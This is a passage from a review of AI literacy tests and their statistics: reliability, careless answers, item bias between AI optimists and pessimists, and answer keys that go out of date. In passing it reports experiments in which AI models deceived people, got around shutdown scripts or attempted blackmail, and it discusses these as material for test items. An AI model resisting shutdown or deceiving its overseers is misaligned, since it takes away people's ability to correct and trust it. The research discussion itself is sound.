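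The ten-item short form, AILIT-S, takes under five minutes, compared with about 12 for the full test. Hornberger and colleagues randomly split the 1,465 students into two halves, using one to choose the items and the other to check them. This is good practice because the items that perform best in one group do so partly by luck. Among students in the second half, scores on the short and long forms correlated at 0.91.

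That figure is inflated because the ten short-form answers also count toward the long-form score, so any lucky guess raises both. If students had taken the two forms separately, with different questions on the same knowledge, the correlation would have been at most about 0.67, given the published reliabilities. The researchers recommend using the short form only to compare groups and the long form for certification or selection. Even the long form seems too imprecise for those uses. With an alpha of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the 95% band around one person's score extends almost five points in each direction.

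### GLAT and the studies that repeated it

More research groups have checked GLAT, the test of generative AI literacy, than any other test here, and they disagree about how reliable it is.

Jin and colleagues took the 25 concepts in their test from 19 documents, including research articles and material from AI companies. After dropping five items, they gave the other 20 to 355 students, and alpha was 0.80. Their evidence that the test covers the right content is weaker. Experts reviewed the items, but the published ratings come from the 200 students in the first trial, and people who are still learning a subject are poorly placed to notice what a test leaves out. Those students gave the test an average of 4.35 out of 5 for covering a broad range of necessary concepts.

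The researchers also checked whether GLAT scores predict performance, which few test makers do. Eighty-three students with a background in medicine, nursing or other healthcare looked at charts about nurses' teamwork in a simulated ward. They wrote a 100-word analysis and answered six questions, first alone and then with a chatbot and new data. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on GLAT did 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot, after the researchers controlled for their unaided performance and their skill at reading charts. Self-rated skill with ChatGPT did not significantly predict performance. Because the sample was small, the 95% interval for the 0.22 estimate runs from about 0.01 to 0.43, so the link may be moderate or almost nonexistent.

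In a much larger study in 2025, Finney, Mehou and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students*) gave all 25 original items to new students at James Madison University (3,037 in the analysis) and Auburn University (3,709). On the 20-item version, alpha was 0.75 at James Madison, where students got 54% of the items right, and 0.76 at Auburn, where they got 63% right.

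Testing all 25 items also meant retesting the five discarded ones. Three did badly again, but two did well enough to keep, including the question on why model alignment is important. About 36% of the students gave the keyed answer to the alignment question, and the share was 38 percentage points higher among the top-scoring 27% of students than among the bottom 27%. If total scores follow a bell curve, this gap corresponds to an item-total correlation of roughly 0.32. This is within the margin of error of the original result, so dropping the test's only alignment question was probably a mistake.

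In a master's thesis at James Madison University, Castleton (2026) analyzed the answers of 543 graduating seniors who took GLAT as part of a longer series of tests. After removing weak items, Castleton found that reliability was below the generally accepted minimum, which is usually at least 0.70. Scores did not correlate with how often students used AI or with their attitudes to it. Castleton suggests that earlier reliability estimates may be too high because they came from low-stakes tests and researchers had not filtered out students who made no effort.

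A smaller study had a similar result. In *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy*, Das, Thompson and Bego (2026) surveyed 263 first-year engineering students at the University of Louisville. They removed 30 incomplete responses and 21 with suspicious patterns, such as the same rating for every statement. Among the remaining 212 students, 11 GLAT items had an alpha of 0.53. A 20-item test of the same quality would reach about 0.67, still below the usual threshold.

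Neither study proves that careless students inflated the earlier figures. Das and colleagues left out the most technical items, and students on one engineering course may have fairly similar knowledge, which would lower alpha. Seniors at one university may also be more alike than people in a paid online panel. Researchers would have to calculate alpha for the same group before and after removing careless respondents to settle the question.

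### How careless answers can raise alpha

People who click at random often make a test look more reliable. On a four-option test they get about a quarter of the items right, while everyone else does much better. Each item therefore separates careful people from careless ones, which makes the items correlate with each other.

Suppose careful people have a 70% chance of getting each of 20 items right. They average 14 points, with a standard deviation of 3. Careless people guess on every item and average 5 points. The table shows alpha for three mixtures of the two groups, calculated with the formula from the previous section.

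*Illustration only: an invented 20-item test*

| Share who guess everything | Average score | Sum of item variances | Variance of total scores | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.0 | 4.2 | 9.0 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 13.6 | 4.4 | 12.6 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 13.1 | 4.5 | 15.8 | 0.75 |

All three rows have the same questions and the same careful people. Adding the guessers hardly changes the item variances but greatly increases the spread of total scores, so alpha rises from poor to acceptable. Alpha still correctly describes the mixed group, whose scores do reflect consistent differences between people, but many of those differences are in effort rather than knowledge of AI.

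Guessers raise alpha only if careful people score well above chance. If careful people averaged 6 points instead of 14, with the same standard deviation, adding 10% guessers would lower alpha slightly, from 0.56 to 0.54. Careless answers therefore inflate alpha most on easy tests, and a safety test for the general public might well be easy.

Some of the James Madison students may have guessed their answers. Finney and colleagues also asked how often students use generative AI for academic work. The 26 who chose "Always" averaged 6.04 points out of 20 on GLAT, with a standard deviation of 2.05. Pure guessing would give an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.94. The researchers conclude that students with lower AI literacy were more likely to overuse AI tools, but many of the 26 may instead have chosen all their answers without reading, including "Always". If all 26 did so, and careless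 students were spread evenly over the five usage answers, there were about 130 of them, or 4% of the James Madison sample. This is a rough estimate, but in the invented example 5% was enough to raise alpha by 0.13.

Careless students also lower the average, so the 54% may understate what James Madison students know. Differences in effort could explain part of the gap between the two universities, since James Madison students took GLAT as the second test in a two-hour session, while Auburn students took it at home before orientation. Finney and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure effort and recommend doing so.

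A safety test in an online survey usually has no consequences for the people who take it, so its makers should expect the same problem. They can include an item that tells people which option to choose, record response times and ask people at the end how hard they tried. They should set the exclusion rules before looking at the scores, because otherwise they may be tempted to exclude people whose answers make the statistics look worse. They can't exclude people for low scores, since some people try hard and know very little. Reporting alpha and the average score with and without the excluded people would let readers judge how much the rules affect the results.

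### Tests for adults outside universities

Students are convenient to test, but a survey of the public needs items that work for people of all ages and levels of education. AICOS comes closer to this because its makers recruited 514 native German speakers in Germany, aged 18 to 74, of whom 38% were students. They took most of the items from a pool of 282 collected from older tests and online courses. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* reports an alpha of 0.83 for the final test, which is probably slightly too high because the researchers used the same people's answers to choose the items and to evaluate them.

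The evidence from other measures is broad but has similar weaknesses. The knowledge test that correlated 0.58 with AICOS consisted of 12 questions from two older tests that had also supplied items for AICOS, so the two may agree partly because they share the same gaps. AICOS scores also correlated 0.42 with a five-question quiz on data science and computing. The paper calls this predictive validity, although people took the quiz in the same session. People with a background in computer science scored higher than others by a little under half a standard deviation. These results support the claim that AICOS measures technical knowledge of AI. Similar results would be much weaker evidence that a safety test is valid, because a programmer may know no more than a nurse about how an AI agent could escape supervision.

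Men scored 1.6 points higher than women on AICOS, which the paper interprets as a sign of real differences in ability. On GLAT, women scored about half a point higher than men at both American universities. Both results could be right, since the tests cover different material and were given in different countries, but researchers should always check for differential item functioning (DIF) before interpreting a gap of this kind.

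Two other tests were designed for adults in general. SAIL4ALL (Soto-Sanfiel, Angulo-Brunet and Lutz, 2024) is intended, according to its title, for "all adult populations and settings". Klein-Avraham, Ston and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring different types and domains of AI knowledge*, gave a 26-item test to 800 internet users in Israel. They distinguish three types of knowledge: what AI is, how it works and is used, and what characterizes its outputs. Each type can concern the technology, its users or society. Factor analysis showed an acceptable fit, and scores were related to trust in generative AI and attitudes toward AI as expected. The link with trust came from knowledge about AI outputs and about society. A single total score would have hidden this, which is a good argument for such a framework. But with 26 items, each of the nine combinations has only about three, so reporting nine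 separate scores for one person would be risky.

### How many items concern safety

Most of these tests contain some material on risk. A generous count of GLAT includes every item about a harm or failure of AI, or about how people can guard against one. By this standard, nine of the 20 items qualify:

- four on checking or correcting unreliable and outdated output
- one on recognizing a fake video
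- one on biased hiring decisions
- one on a medical system whose reasoning doctors cannot follow
- one on restricting harmful content
- one on privacy

None is about an AI system that pursues the wrong goal, deceives its supervisors or resists shutdown. The statistical selection removed five items, including two of the original test's 11 safety items: the question on alignment and one on cloning a person's voice.

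Three of the 28 Hornberger items appear from their labels to be about safety: one covers opaque "black box" systems, one societal challenges and one the risks of AI. Two others, on human influence, may touch on oversight. In the international study, 62% of students answered the risk item correctly, and its discrimination of 0.50 was the highest of all 30 items. The short form keeps the risk and black box items.

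AICOS has six items on ethics, a category that includes safety along with fairness, responsibility and transparency. Scores on these six had a reliability of 0.73, the highest of any area in the test, compared with 0.60 for the 11 items on understanding AI. Together with the Hornberger risk item, this suggests that items about risk can work at least as well statistically as items about technology. These results don't show that the items measure knowledge, because people who share the test maker's values may also answer ethics questions consistently.

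Staff at Auburn wrote three extra items on AI agents, which GLAT does not cover and students will increasingly encounter. Only 49% of the students at the two universities could identify a key challenge of such systems. Finney and colleagues describe the three items as very highly discriminating, with values of up to 1.0, the maximum. Such values are almost automatic on a three-item scale, because if at least 27% of the students get all three right and at least 27% get none right, every item will perfectly separate the top group from the bottom group. The alpha of 0.73 is also less impressive than it looks, because two of the items test almost the same knowledge of how agentic AI differs from other AI. Replacing one of them with an item on when a person should stop an agent would make the scale a better measure of what students understand about safety.

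None of the tests described here is devoted to alignment or catastrophic risk. A safety test could borrow some of their items on errors, bias and fakes, preferably unchanged so that its makers could compare results. It would still need its own evidence of validity.

### What researchers have added since the 2024 review

Some of the gaps that Lintner identified are now smaller. The Hornberger test has evidence from three countries, and several groups have tried GLAT on new students. Measurement error is also better documented. For AICOS, reliability ranges from 0.93 for people slightly below average to 0.77 for the most knowledgeable. For GLAT, the standard error is about 0.43 on the ability scale where the test is most precise. These figures come from a single sitting, so they don't include the effect of a bad night's sleep or a distracting room.

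The validation studies of GLAT, AICOS and the international Hornberger test, the three tests with the most detailed evidence, each gave people the test only once, so evidence of retest reliability is still missing. A retest would be fairly easy to add to a safety test. If 200 people took it twice, two weeks apart, and the scores correlated 0.70, the 95% interval would be about 0.62 to 0.76. Careless respondents would be a problem here too, because someone who clicks at random both times will get two similarly low scores, which can inflate the correlation.

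Evidence of responsiveness is also rare. Finney and colleagues describe two earlier studies from Hong Kong in which university students took a 14-item test before and after a seven-hour AI course. Their average score rose from about 45% to about 61%. This is the right kind of study, but the test had a reliability of only 0.66, and some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions before. A comparison group that took the test twice without the course would show how much of the gain came from repetition. For a safety test, the course should also leave out the exact cases used in the items, or a higher score might only mean that people remember those cases.

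The table compares the main studies. The last column uses the generous count described above.

| Test and study | People | Items | Model | Main evidence | Safety items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hornberger test, Hornberger and colleagues | 1,465 students in three countries | 28 | Three-parameter | Alpha 0.74; no DIF by gender, and two items with DIF by country removed | About 3 |
| AILIT-S, Hornberger and colleagues | Half of the same students | 10 | Three-parameter | Alpha 0.61; correlates 0.91 with the long form that contains it | 2 |
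| GLAT, Jin and colleagues | 355 students | 20 | Two-parameter | Alpha 0.80; predicted work with a chatbot among 83 others | 9 |
| GLAT, Finney and colleagues | 6,746 new students | 20 | Three-parameter | Alpha 0.77 for both universities together; no filter for effort | 9 |
| GLAT, Castleton | 543 graduating seniors | Weak items removed | Two-parameter | Reliability below accepted thresholds | At most 9 |
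| AICOS, *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* | 514 adults in Germany | 51 | Three-parameter | Alpha 0.83; correlates 0.58 with items from older tests | Up to 6 in the ethics area |
| Klein-Avraham and colleagues | 800 adults in Israel | 26 | Factor analysis | Acceptable fit; expected links with trust and attitudes | Mostly in the society domain, if any |

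## Separating knowledge from opinions about AI risk

An item about risk can have good statistics and still measure agreement with the test maker. Suppose a test scores "true" as the right answer to "Highly capable AI agents will resist being switched off". A philosopher who can explain the argument for this claim but thinks it fails would lose the point, while someone who has only seen films about killer robots would gain it. A test with ten such items would rank people largely by how worried they are.

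Asking people what an argument is, rather than whether it is true, should separate their knowledge from their opinions. Surveys of science literacy have tried this approach for two decades, and their results show that changing a few words in a question can greatly change the answers.

### "According to the theory of evolution"

For decades, US surveys have asked people whether it is true that humans developed from earlier species of animals and that the universe began with a huge explosion. Some surveys added an opening phrase to the statements, "according to the theory of evolution" or "according to astronomers", for a random half of respondents. The National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation, describes one such experiment from 2004 in the chapter *Science and Technology*. NCSE's *Evolution in Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* covers a repeat in 2012.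 The Yale law professor Dan Kahan, in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, tried both versions of the evolution item on a representative sample of 2,000 Americans in 2014.

| Share answering "true" | Evolution, plain | Evolution, "according to" | Big bang, plain | Big bang, "according to" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 44% | 74% | 35% | 62% |
| 2012 | 48% | 72% | 39% | 60% |
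| 2014 (Kahan) | 55% | 81% | not asked | not asked |

Roughly a quarter of Americans apparently know what the theory says and reject it. Kahan found that the plain evolution item worked very differently for religious and nonreligious people. Among people with average scores on a test of science comprehension, the chance of answering "true" was about 80% for the less religious and 30% for the more religious. Even a religious person in the top 1% on science comprehension had about a 23% chance. When the item included the opening phrase, the difference between the groups disappeared.

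Events have also hardly changed scores on the plain items. The National Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020) lists 45% correct for evolution in 1985 and 49% in 2018. Over a similar period, the share who knew that antibiotics don't kill viruses doubled from 25% to 50%. The Board left the evolution and big bang items out of its 2010 edition, and Physics Today's *A fresh look required for S&T indicators survey* (2010) reports that officials defended the decision by calling the items flawed indicators of knowledge. Later editions discuss the two items again but keep them out of the knowledge score.

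A higher share of correct answers doesn't prove that the new wording is better, because mentioning scientists may give the answer away. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) therefore compared answers to each version with scores on nine other science questions. People who got the "according to" evolution item right scored 1.7 points higher on those nine questions than people who got it wrong. The difference was 1.1 points for the plain version and 1.0 for a version about the evolution of elephants. The opening phrase seems to have made the item a better measure of knowledge as well as an easier one. A test of AI safety knowledge could compare alternative wordings in the same way.

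### What people think climate scientists believe

Kahan then wrote a nine-item test of climate science. Most items begin with words such as "Climate scientists believe that". He also wanted some of the correct answers to be ones that a worried person would tend to reject. Seven items contain claims that sound like bad news about the climate.

| Claim | Correct answer in 2014 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
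| Global warming will flood many coastal regions | True | 81% |
| 2000–2009 was warmer than 1990–1999 | True | 69% |
| Nuclear power contributes to global warming | False | 52% |
| Rising carbon dioxide will reduce photosynthesis | False | 32% |
| Global warming will increase the risk of skin cancer | False | 31% |
| Global warming has made hurricanes more frequent and severe | False | 21% |
| A melting North Pole ice cap would raise sea levels | False | 14% |

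On average, 75% accepted the two true claims, but about 70% also accepted the five false ones. Most people evidently had a general feeling that global warming is bad and answered accordingly. A test with only the two true claims would have made the public look well informed.

Kahan's answer key still slightly favors people who reject claims. Five of the seven are false, so someone who rejected them all without reading them would get five right, while someone who accepted them all would get two. A fairer set would contain about as many true claims as false ones.

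Even so, the test separated knowledge from opinion fairly well. In the same sample, 75% of left-leaning people and 22% of right-leaning people believed that humans are the main cause of global warming, but scores on the climate test were not meaningfully related to political outlook. People who believed in human-caused warming scored no better than people who didn't, and the highest scorers were the most divided in their beliefs. Kahan also cites research on teaching evolution, which found that students who mastered the theory were no more likely to say they believed it.

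### Using attribution in a safety test

Wording a test item with "according to" lets people show that they know a claim without endorsing it. This wording suits items about instrumental convergence or the orthogonality thesis.

A test can ask what climate scientists believe about the causes of global warming because they broadly agree, but AI researchers in Field's survey were divided about risks from advanced AI. An item that begins "AI experts believe" may therefore have no correct answer. Writers can attribute the claim to a named person, paper or thesis instead.

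Attribution can also make guessing easier. Someone who has never read safety research may choose the most frightening option each time, assuming that safety researchers expect the worst. Some items should therefore attribute a reassuring finding to a safety study. One such item could ask what happened when Google DeepMind researchers told three leading models that a shutdown takes precedence even over unfinished tasks. The correct answer is that the models stopped avoiding shutdown.

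Mentioning a source can also provoke people. Kahan suspects that some conservatives hear a question about the scientific consensus on climate change as an insult to their side. If AI risk also becomes a party issue, items that name a well-known advocate or critic may partly measure what people think of that person. A test maker could check this by naming the source for half of a trial group and writing "one argument is that" for the other half.

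### A poll that linked knowledge to concern

The best-known attempt to relate knowledge of AI to views on its risks is a US poll for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents the answers of 2,000 adults polled between September 29 and October 5, 2025.

The pollsters listed 16 things that AI might do. For each one, people chose "already can", one of three future periods, "never" or "not sure". Most people recognized that AI can already recommend products and translate correctly, and that it can't feel genuine emotions or run a successful company. Just under half correctly answered that AI can already deceive humans, and even fewer correctly answered that AI systems can already act to prevent people from shutting them down.

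The pollsters then divided people by score into a high group (12 to 16 correct answers, 24% of the sample), a moderate group (8 to 11, 61%) and a low group (0 to 7, 15%). In the table, "superhuman AI" means systems that significantly exceed the best human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks, and "expert-level AI" means autonomous systems that match skilled experts on many tasks.

| View | High | Moderate | Low |
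|---|---|---|---|
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Possible loss of control is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm without proper safeguards | 67% | 52% | 30% |
| Nobody should develop superhuman AI, at least until it is known to be safe and controllable | 72% | 64% | 49% |
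| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

The difference of 31 percentage points on extinction is too large to be due to chance. With about 480 high scorers and 300 low scorers, its 95% interval is roughly 24 to 38 points. The published figure of 71% for high scorers who opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions looks wrong, because the shares who opposed, were unsure and supported it add up to 109%. The correct figure is probably about 62%, which would also fit the total for all adults.

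The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) interprets the link between scores and concern to mean that people with more knowledge see both sides and demand tighter safeguards. Bryson Gillette similarly writes that knowledgeable people "readily recognize the risks". Both interpretations go beyond the data. "Recognize" implies that the risks are as serious as high scorers think, which the poll can't show, and the link has at least three possible explanations.

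### Three explanations for the link

The first explanation is that knowledge causes concern. A person who learns that AI systems have deceived people in tests may reasonably become more worried about systems that are far more capable. Concern rose steadily from low to moderate to high scorers, as this explanation predicts, but the other two explanations predict the same pattern.

The second is that concern helps people guess the right answers. Someone who already fears AI may choose "already can" for deception and shutdown avoidance without having heard of any experiment. Suppose a worried person and a relaxed person each get ten of the other 14 items right. The worried one guesses "already can" on both of these items, scores 12 and lands in the high group. The relaxed one guesses "never" on both and stays in the moderate group with ten. Both know the same amount, but the poll would count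 the worried person as more knowledgeable as well as more concerned.

A well-informed skeptic might also lose the point on the shutdown item because of an interpretation. In the experiments described in the first section, models avoided shutdown, but often under unclear instructions. The skeptic might see this as a failure to follow instructions rather than an attempt to prevent shutdown. However, people who think AI can do everything lose points on the items about emotions and running a company, so the whole score can't measure only alarm.

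The third explanation is that low scorers were less engaged, either with AI or with the survey. Among them, 29% had never used AI tools, a higher share than average, and 78% had no college degree. They also endorsed most of the benefits less often, including curing diseases, which is hard to explain if knowing less simply made them less worried. Their answers about superhuman AI varied little across the six benefits and six risks, with between 48% and 59% calling each one a good reason. They endorsed space exploration (51%) and human extinction (48%) as reasons almost equally often. Among high scorers, the range was 53% to 79%.

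Confusing answer options may have added to the problem. People rated the risks using labels such as "very good reason not to develop" and "very bad". Overall, 23% chose the "bad" side for extinction. Some probably meant that extinction is an unconvincing reason to stop, but others may have meant that extinction would be bad. People reading quickly would make this mistake more often.

Disengagement probably explains part of the link but not all of it. For superhuman AI, high scorers were on average 8 points more likely than low scorers to endorse a benefit and 25 points more likely to endorse a risk. If disengagement lowered both kinds of answer equally, about 17 points of the gap in endorsing risks would remain. The confusing options could account for some of those, but the groups also differed by 37 points on the question about the likelihood of harm, which used a scale from 0 to 100 instead.

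People who called themselves experts had views similar to those of low scorers. Among people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 25% expected that something would prevent expert-level AI from being developed, compared with 26% of low scorers and 8% of high scorers. Support for unrestricted development was 46% among the self-described experts and 39% among low scorers. A pollster who measured knowledge with self-ratings would conclude that knowledge makes people less cautious. Some of the self-described experts may have agreed with whatever they read. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, yet 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

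### How to tell the explanations apart

The pollsters could do some of the work without a new survey. They could recalculate the scores without the items on deception and shutdown. If the difference in concern shrank sharply, a likely cause would be that people had guessed answers based on their concern. The pollsters could also compare people with the same education and AI use, and exclude anyone who gave the same answer to a long series of questions.

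Only an experiment can show whether knowledge about AI changes opinions about its risks, or the reverse. The experiment by Hou and colleagues is a useful model. Participants answered questions about AI, read a randomly chosen set of articles, and then answered comparable questions. A similar experiment on knowledge and opinions would need three texts: a neutral account of the tested facts, an alarming article that contains none of those facts, and an article on an unrelated subject.

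| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Knowledge causes concern | The neutral account raises scores and then concern |
| Concern guides guesses | The alarming article raises scores on the deception and shutdown items, though it teaches none of the answers |
| Low scorers are disengaged | Neither text changes the link much, but it weakens among people who pass attention checks |

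More than one of these results could appear. The researchers would need about 350 people for each text to detect a rise from 60% to 70% on one question.

Researchers studying how a text changes opinions should run attention checks before anyone reads it. Hou and colleagues instead excluded people who scored below seven out of nine on questions about what they had read. This removed 3 of the 100 people who read the alarming articles but 38 of 200 in one of the other groups. When a text affects who stays in the sample, the remaining groups may differ for reasons other than the text's effect on opinion.

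### Finding items that favor one side

Checks for differential item functioning (DIF) usually compare people who have the same level of knowledge but differ in gender or language. For an AI safety test, they should also compare AI optimists with pessimists. The test maker can identify these groups with a separate questionnaire, given before the test, about how concerned people are about AI.

The Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard check for differential item functioning (DIF), compares how pessimists and optimists with the same total score do on an item. If pessimists simply knew more, they would do better on the item overall, but no better than optimists with the same total.

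*Illustration only: invented answers from 1,200 people to "AI systems can act to avoid being shut down" (scored as true)*

| Total score | Pessimists right / wrong | Optimists right / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 80 / 120 | 50 / 150 | 2.00 |
| 10–14 | 120 / 80 | 80 / 120 | 2.25 |
| 15–20 | 160 / 40 | 130 / 70 | 2.15 |

The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. In the first row, they are 80/120 = 0.67 for pessimists and 50/150 = 0.33 for optimists, so the odds ratio is 2. The method combines the rows into one ratio:

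Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio = Σ(A × D / T) / Σ(B × C / T)

At each score level, A and B are the numbers of pessimists who answer correctly and incorrectly, C and D are the same numbers for optimists, and T is the total number of people. The symbol Σ means summing over the levels. Here the ratio is (30 + 36 + 28) / (15 + 16 + 13) = 94/44, or 2.14. A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF, but here pessimists have about twice the odds of answering correctly as optimists with similar total scores. A real analysis would use narrower score levels, so that the people in each row are more alike.

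The US testing company ETS usually treats DIF as large if the odds ratio is above about 1.89 or below about 0.53, and is also statistically significantly outside the range from 0.65 to 1.53. The item in the table would meet both conditions, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 2.7. By comparison, Kahan's figures of 80% and 30% for the plain evolution item correspond to an odds ratio of about 9 among people with average science comprehension. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) covers how strict such rules should be and how many people they require.

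The Mantel-Haenszel ratio works best when one group's advantage on an item is similar at every score level. If an item favored pessimists among low scorers and optimists among high scorers, the effects could cancel out. Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* presents logistic regression as an alternative. A logistic regression model can include a term for an advantage that changes with the score.

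### What to do with a flagged item

A flag for differential item functioning (DIF) is a reason to examine an item but does not by itself justify deleting it. Briggs describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for bias, and a 2026 methods review, also titled *Differential Item Functioning*, likewise recommends looking at the item's content and purpose.

The test maker should first consider whether a flag arose by chance. At the 5% significance level, the analysis will flag an average of one in 20 fair items, and a test of 20 fair items has about a 64% chance of producing at least one flag. The testing organization ACT notes in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* that if only about 5% of items are flagged, many of the flags may be false. A second trial group can show whether a flag recurs.

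If it does, the writer can interview a few optimists and pessimists about their answers. Suppose optimists say they know about the shutdown experiments but don't think a simulation shows what AI "can" do. The writer could change the item to "In some experiments, AI models interfered with attempts to shut them down". If the ratio falls close to 1 in the next trial, the old wording was the problem.

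If optimists have instead never heard of the experiments, perhaps because they read different news, the item measures a real difference in knowledge. Deleting it would hide a difference the test is supposed to find. The test maker should keep the item if the blueprint calls for it, and check whether the test also includes questions about things optimists are more likely to have read about, such as safeguards that worked.

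### When most items lean the same way

The Mantel-Haenszel method uses the total score to identify people with equal knowledge. If most items favor pessimists, the total score will too.

If pessimists are 10 percentage points more likely than equally knowledgeable optimists to get each of 20 items right, their totals will be two points higher on average. When the method compares a pessimist and an optimist who both scored 14, the optimist's knowledge is worth about two more points. That extra knowledge cancels out the pessimist's advantage on every item, so no item looks unfair. If the test maker then replaced one of the 20 with a fair item, the method might flag the new item as favoring optimists.

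More advanced statistics can't solve this problem alone. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) gives the reason in a model that splits the pessimists' advantage on an item into two parts:

advantage on item j = a_j × β + γ_j

Here β is how much more pessimists know on average, a_j is item j's discrimination, and γ_j is the unfair advantage DIF gives them on that item. Adding any number c to β and subtracting a_j × c from each γ_j leaves their total advantage on every item unchanged. If a_j is 1 for all items and pessimists have an advantage of 0.75 on each, the same answers could arise because pessimists know more (β = 0.75, γ_j = 0) or because every item unfairly favors them (β = 0, γ_j = 0.75).

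One solution is to include a few items that the test maker has independent reasons to consider neutral, which DIF researchers call anchors. Questions about how a language model produces text might work, since their answers are neither frightening nor comforting. Another solution is to assume that most items are free of DIF, as *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) does. That assumption is reasonable for an arithmetic test but risky for a test whose writers all share a view of AI.

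It is safer to prevent the lean when writing the items. A 20-item test could have eight items with an alarming correct answer, eight with a reassuring one and four that are neutral. A person who always chose the most alarming option would get eight items right, and perhaps one of the neutral ones by luck, for a total of nine. A person who always chose the most reassuring option would score the same. But random guessing on four-option items earns only about five points, so a strong opinion would still raise a person's score.

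Items like the one about the blackmail experiment avoid this because some of their wrong options exaggerate the danger and another dismisses it. Someone who always picks the most alarming or the most reassuring option scores no points on them.

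## Keeping the test correct as AI and its vocabulary change

In July 2021 the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) gave 1,547 US adults a quiz of 20 statements about AI to mark "true", "false" or "don't know". Only 16% scored above the pass mark of 60%. *America needs AI literacy now* (DeCario, 2023) concluded from this that most Americans are AI illiterate. However, some answers marked wrong in 2021 would be right today.

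### Three answers that expired

The answer key marked the three statements in the table as false. The figures for the first two come from *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101*, an article in AI researcher Andrew Ng's newsletter, and the third figure is from DeCario.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Share who said "true" | Smallest gain in the average score if the key reverses |
|---|---|---|
| AI can write basic software by itself | 79% | 0.79 − 0.21 = 0.58 |
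| AI can transcribe conversations as well as a human adult | 64% | 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 |
| AI is a single program that can do a broad range of tasks | 70% | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |

The answer key for the software question went out of date almost at once. The survey ran from July 13 to 15, according to GeekWire. In August, OpenAI released Codex, a model that wrote simple programs from instructions in English. AI2 didn't publish the survey results until December. In 2026, people can describe a small program to a chatbot and get working code.

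The answer key for the transcription statement was already doubtful in 2021. In 2016, Microsoft researchers had reported that their system made about as many mistakes as professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone calls. Speech recognition has improved since then, so "true" is now the better answer for a clear recording. That answer is less certain for a recording of five people talking over one another in a noisy café, and the statement doesn't specify the conditions.

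The third statement mixes two claims. It is still false that AI is a single program. But DeCario justifies the answer key by comparing AI programs to savants that can perform only narrow tasks, which is no longer true. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, from November 2026, describes a test with real tasks from many professions. Its designers had to guard against people pasting a task into the AI assistant and submitting the reply, because one assistant can often do the whole job. A reviewer should split the statement in two rather than reverse the key.

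Suppose AI2 reversed all three keys and rescored the answers from 2021. On the software statement, at most 21% of people earned the point under the old key, and probably fewer, since some of that 21% chose "don't know". Under the new key 79% would earn it, raising the average score by at least 0.58 points. The three statements together would add at least 1.26 points out of 20, or 2.13 if everyone who didn't say "true" had said "don't know". The increase would not reflect any learning, because the answers are the same.

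Some people's results would improve and others' would get worse. For example, someone who passed with 13 points, including three from these statements, would drop to 10 and fail. Researchers comparing 2021 with 2026 should score each year's answers with the key that was correct at the time and leave the three statements out of the comparison, because otherwise a person who answers "true" both times would appear to have improved.

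Some test items have no clear correct answer from the start. One AI2 statement was about whether AI can analyze chest X-rays at least as accurately as a radiologist. Ng had contributed to research on a system that performed about as well as humans, but systems that beat humans in a laboratory often do worse elsewhere, and Ng leaned toward "don't know". Updating the answer key can't fix this item, because the statement doesn't specify the system, the diseases or the hospital.

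### Four ways an item goes out of date

AI2's software statement failed because a fact changed. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes more examples, which the researchers found when they gave the original 2022 version of the Hornberger test to US Navy robotics trainees in 2024. One item assumed that humans are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems, and another that people can identify an AI system by making ironic remarks. Neither assumption still held. The researchers dropped 17 of the 30 items as esoteric, outdated or off topic, and wrote 13 new ones.

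A change in a chatbot can also make a practical task useless within months. *Assessing AI skills* (Arieli-Attali, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which ten Israeli ninth graders planned a class trip with ChatGPT in June 2024 and checked its answers. The chatbot invented restaurants and put breakfast and lunch more than eight hours' drive apart. By March 2025 its answers were almost entirely accurate. Students still ought to check such details, but the task no longer showed who could find an error.

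All these answer keys depended on something AI could not do. A statement about such a limit may become false with the next release, whereas a statement about what AI can do usually stays true. The Future of Life Institute's poll will need the same check, because it scored people's answers on whether AI can already run a successful company.

Wrong options can also become outdated. Pew Research Center's *How much do you know about digital topics?* includes a question on how models such as ChatGPT come up with answers. One wrong option is that they search the internet and summarize the top results. ChatGPT could not do that when it came out in 2022, but it can now, so a regular user has good reason to choose that option.

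An item may also fail because a word changes meaning, which the next subsection covers, or because researchers overturn or reinterpret a finding. For example, a test writer who saw only the early results of the shutdown experiments in the first section might have scored "a drive to survive" as the correct explanation for why models got around the shutdown script. Google DeepMind later found that clear instructions eliminated the behavior in three models, which would have undermined that answer. An item about what the models did would still have been correct, because the new result changed only the explanation.

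Finally, news coverage can make an item easier. Suppose a question is about a chatbot that invents court cases, and newspapers then report that a judge has fined a lawyer for citing such cases. Many people will now answer correctly because they remember the story. They have learned something if they also do better on other questions about invented facts, but the item has drifted if they improve only on this one.

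### When the safety words change

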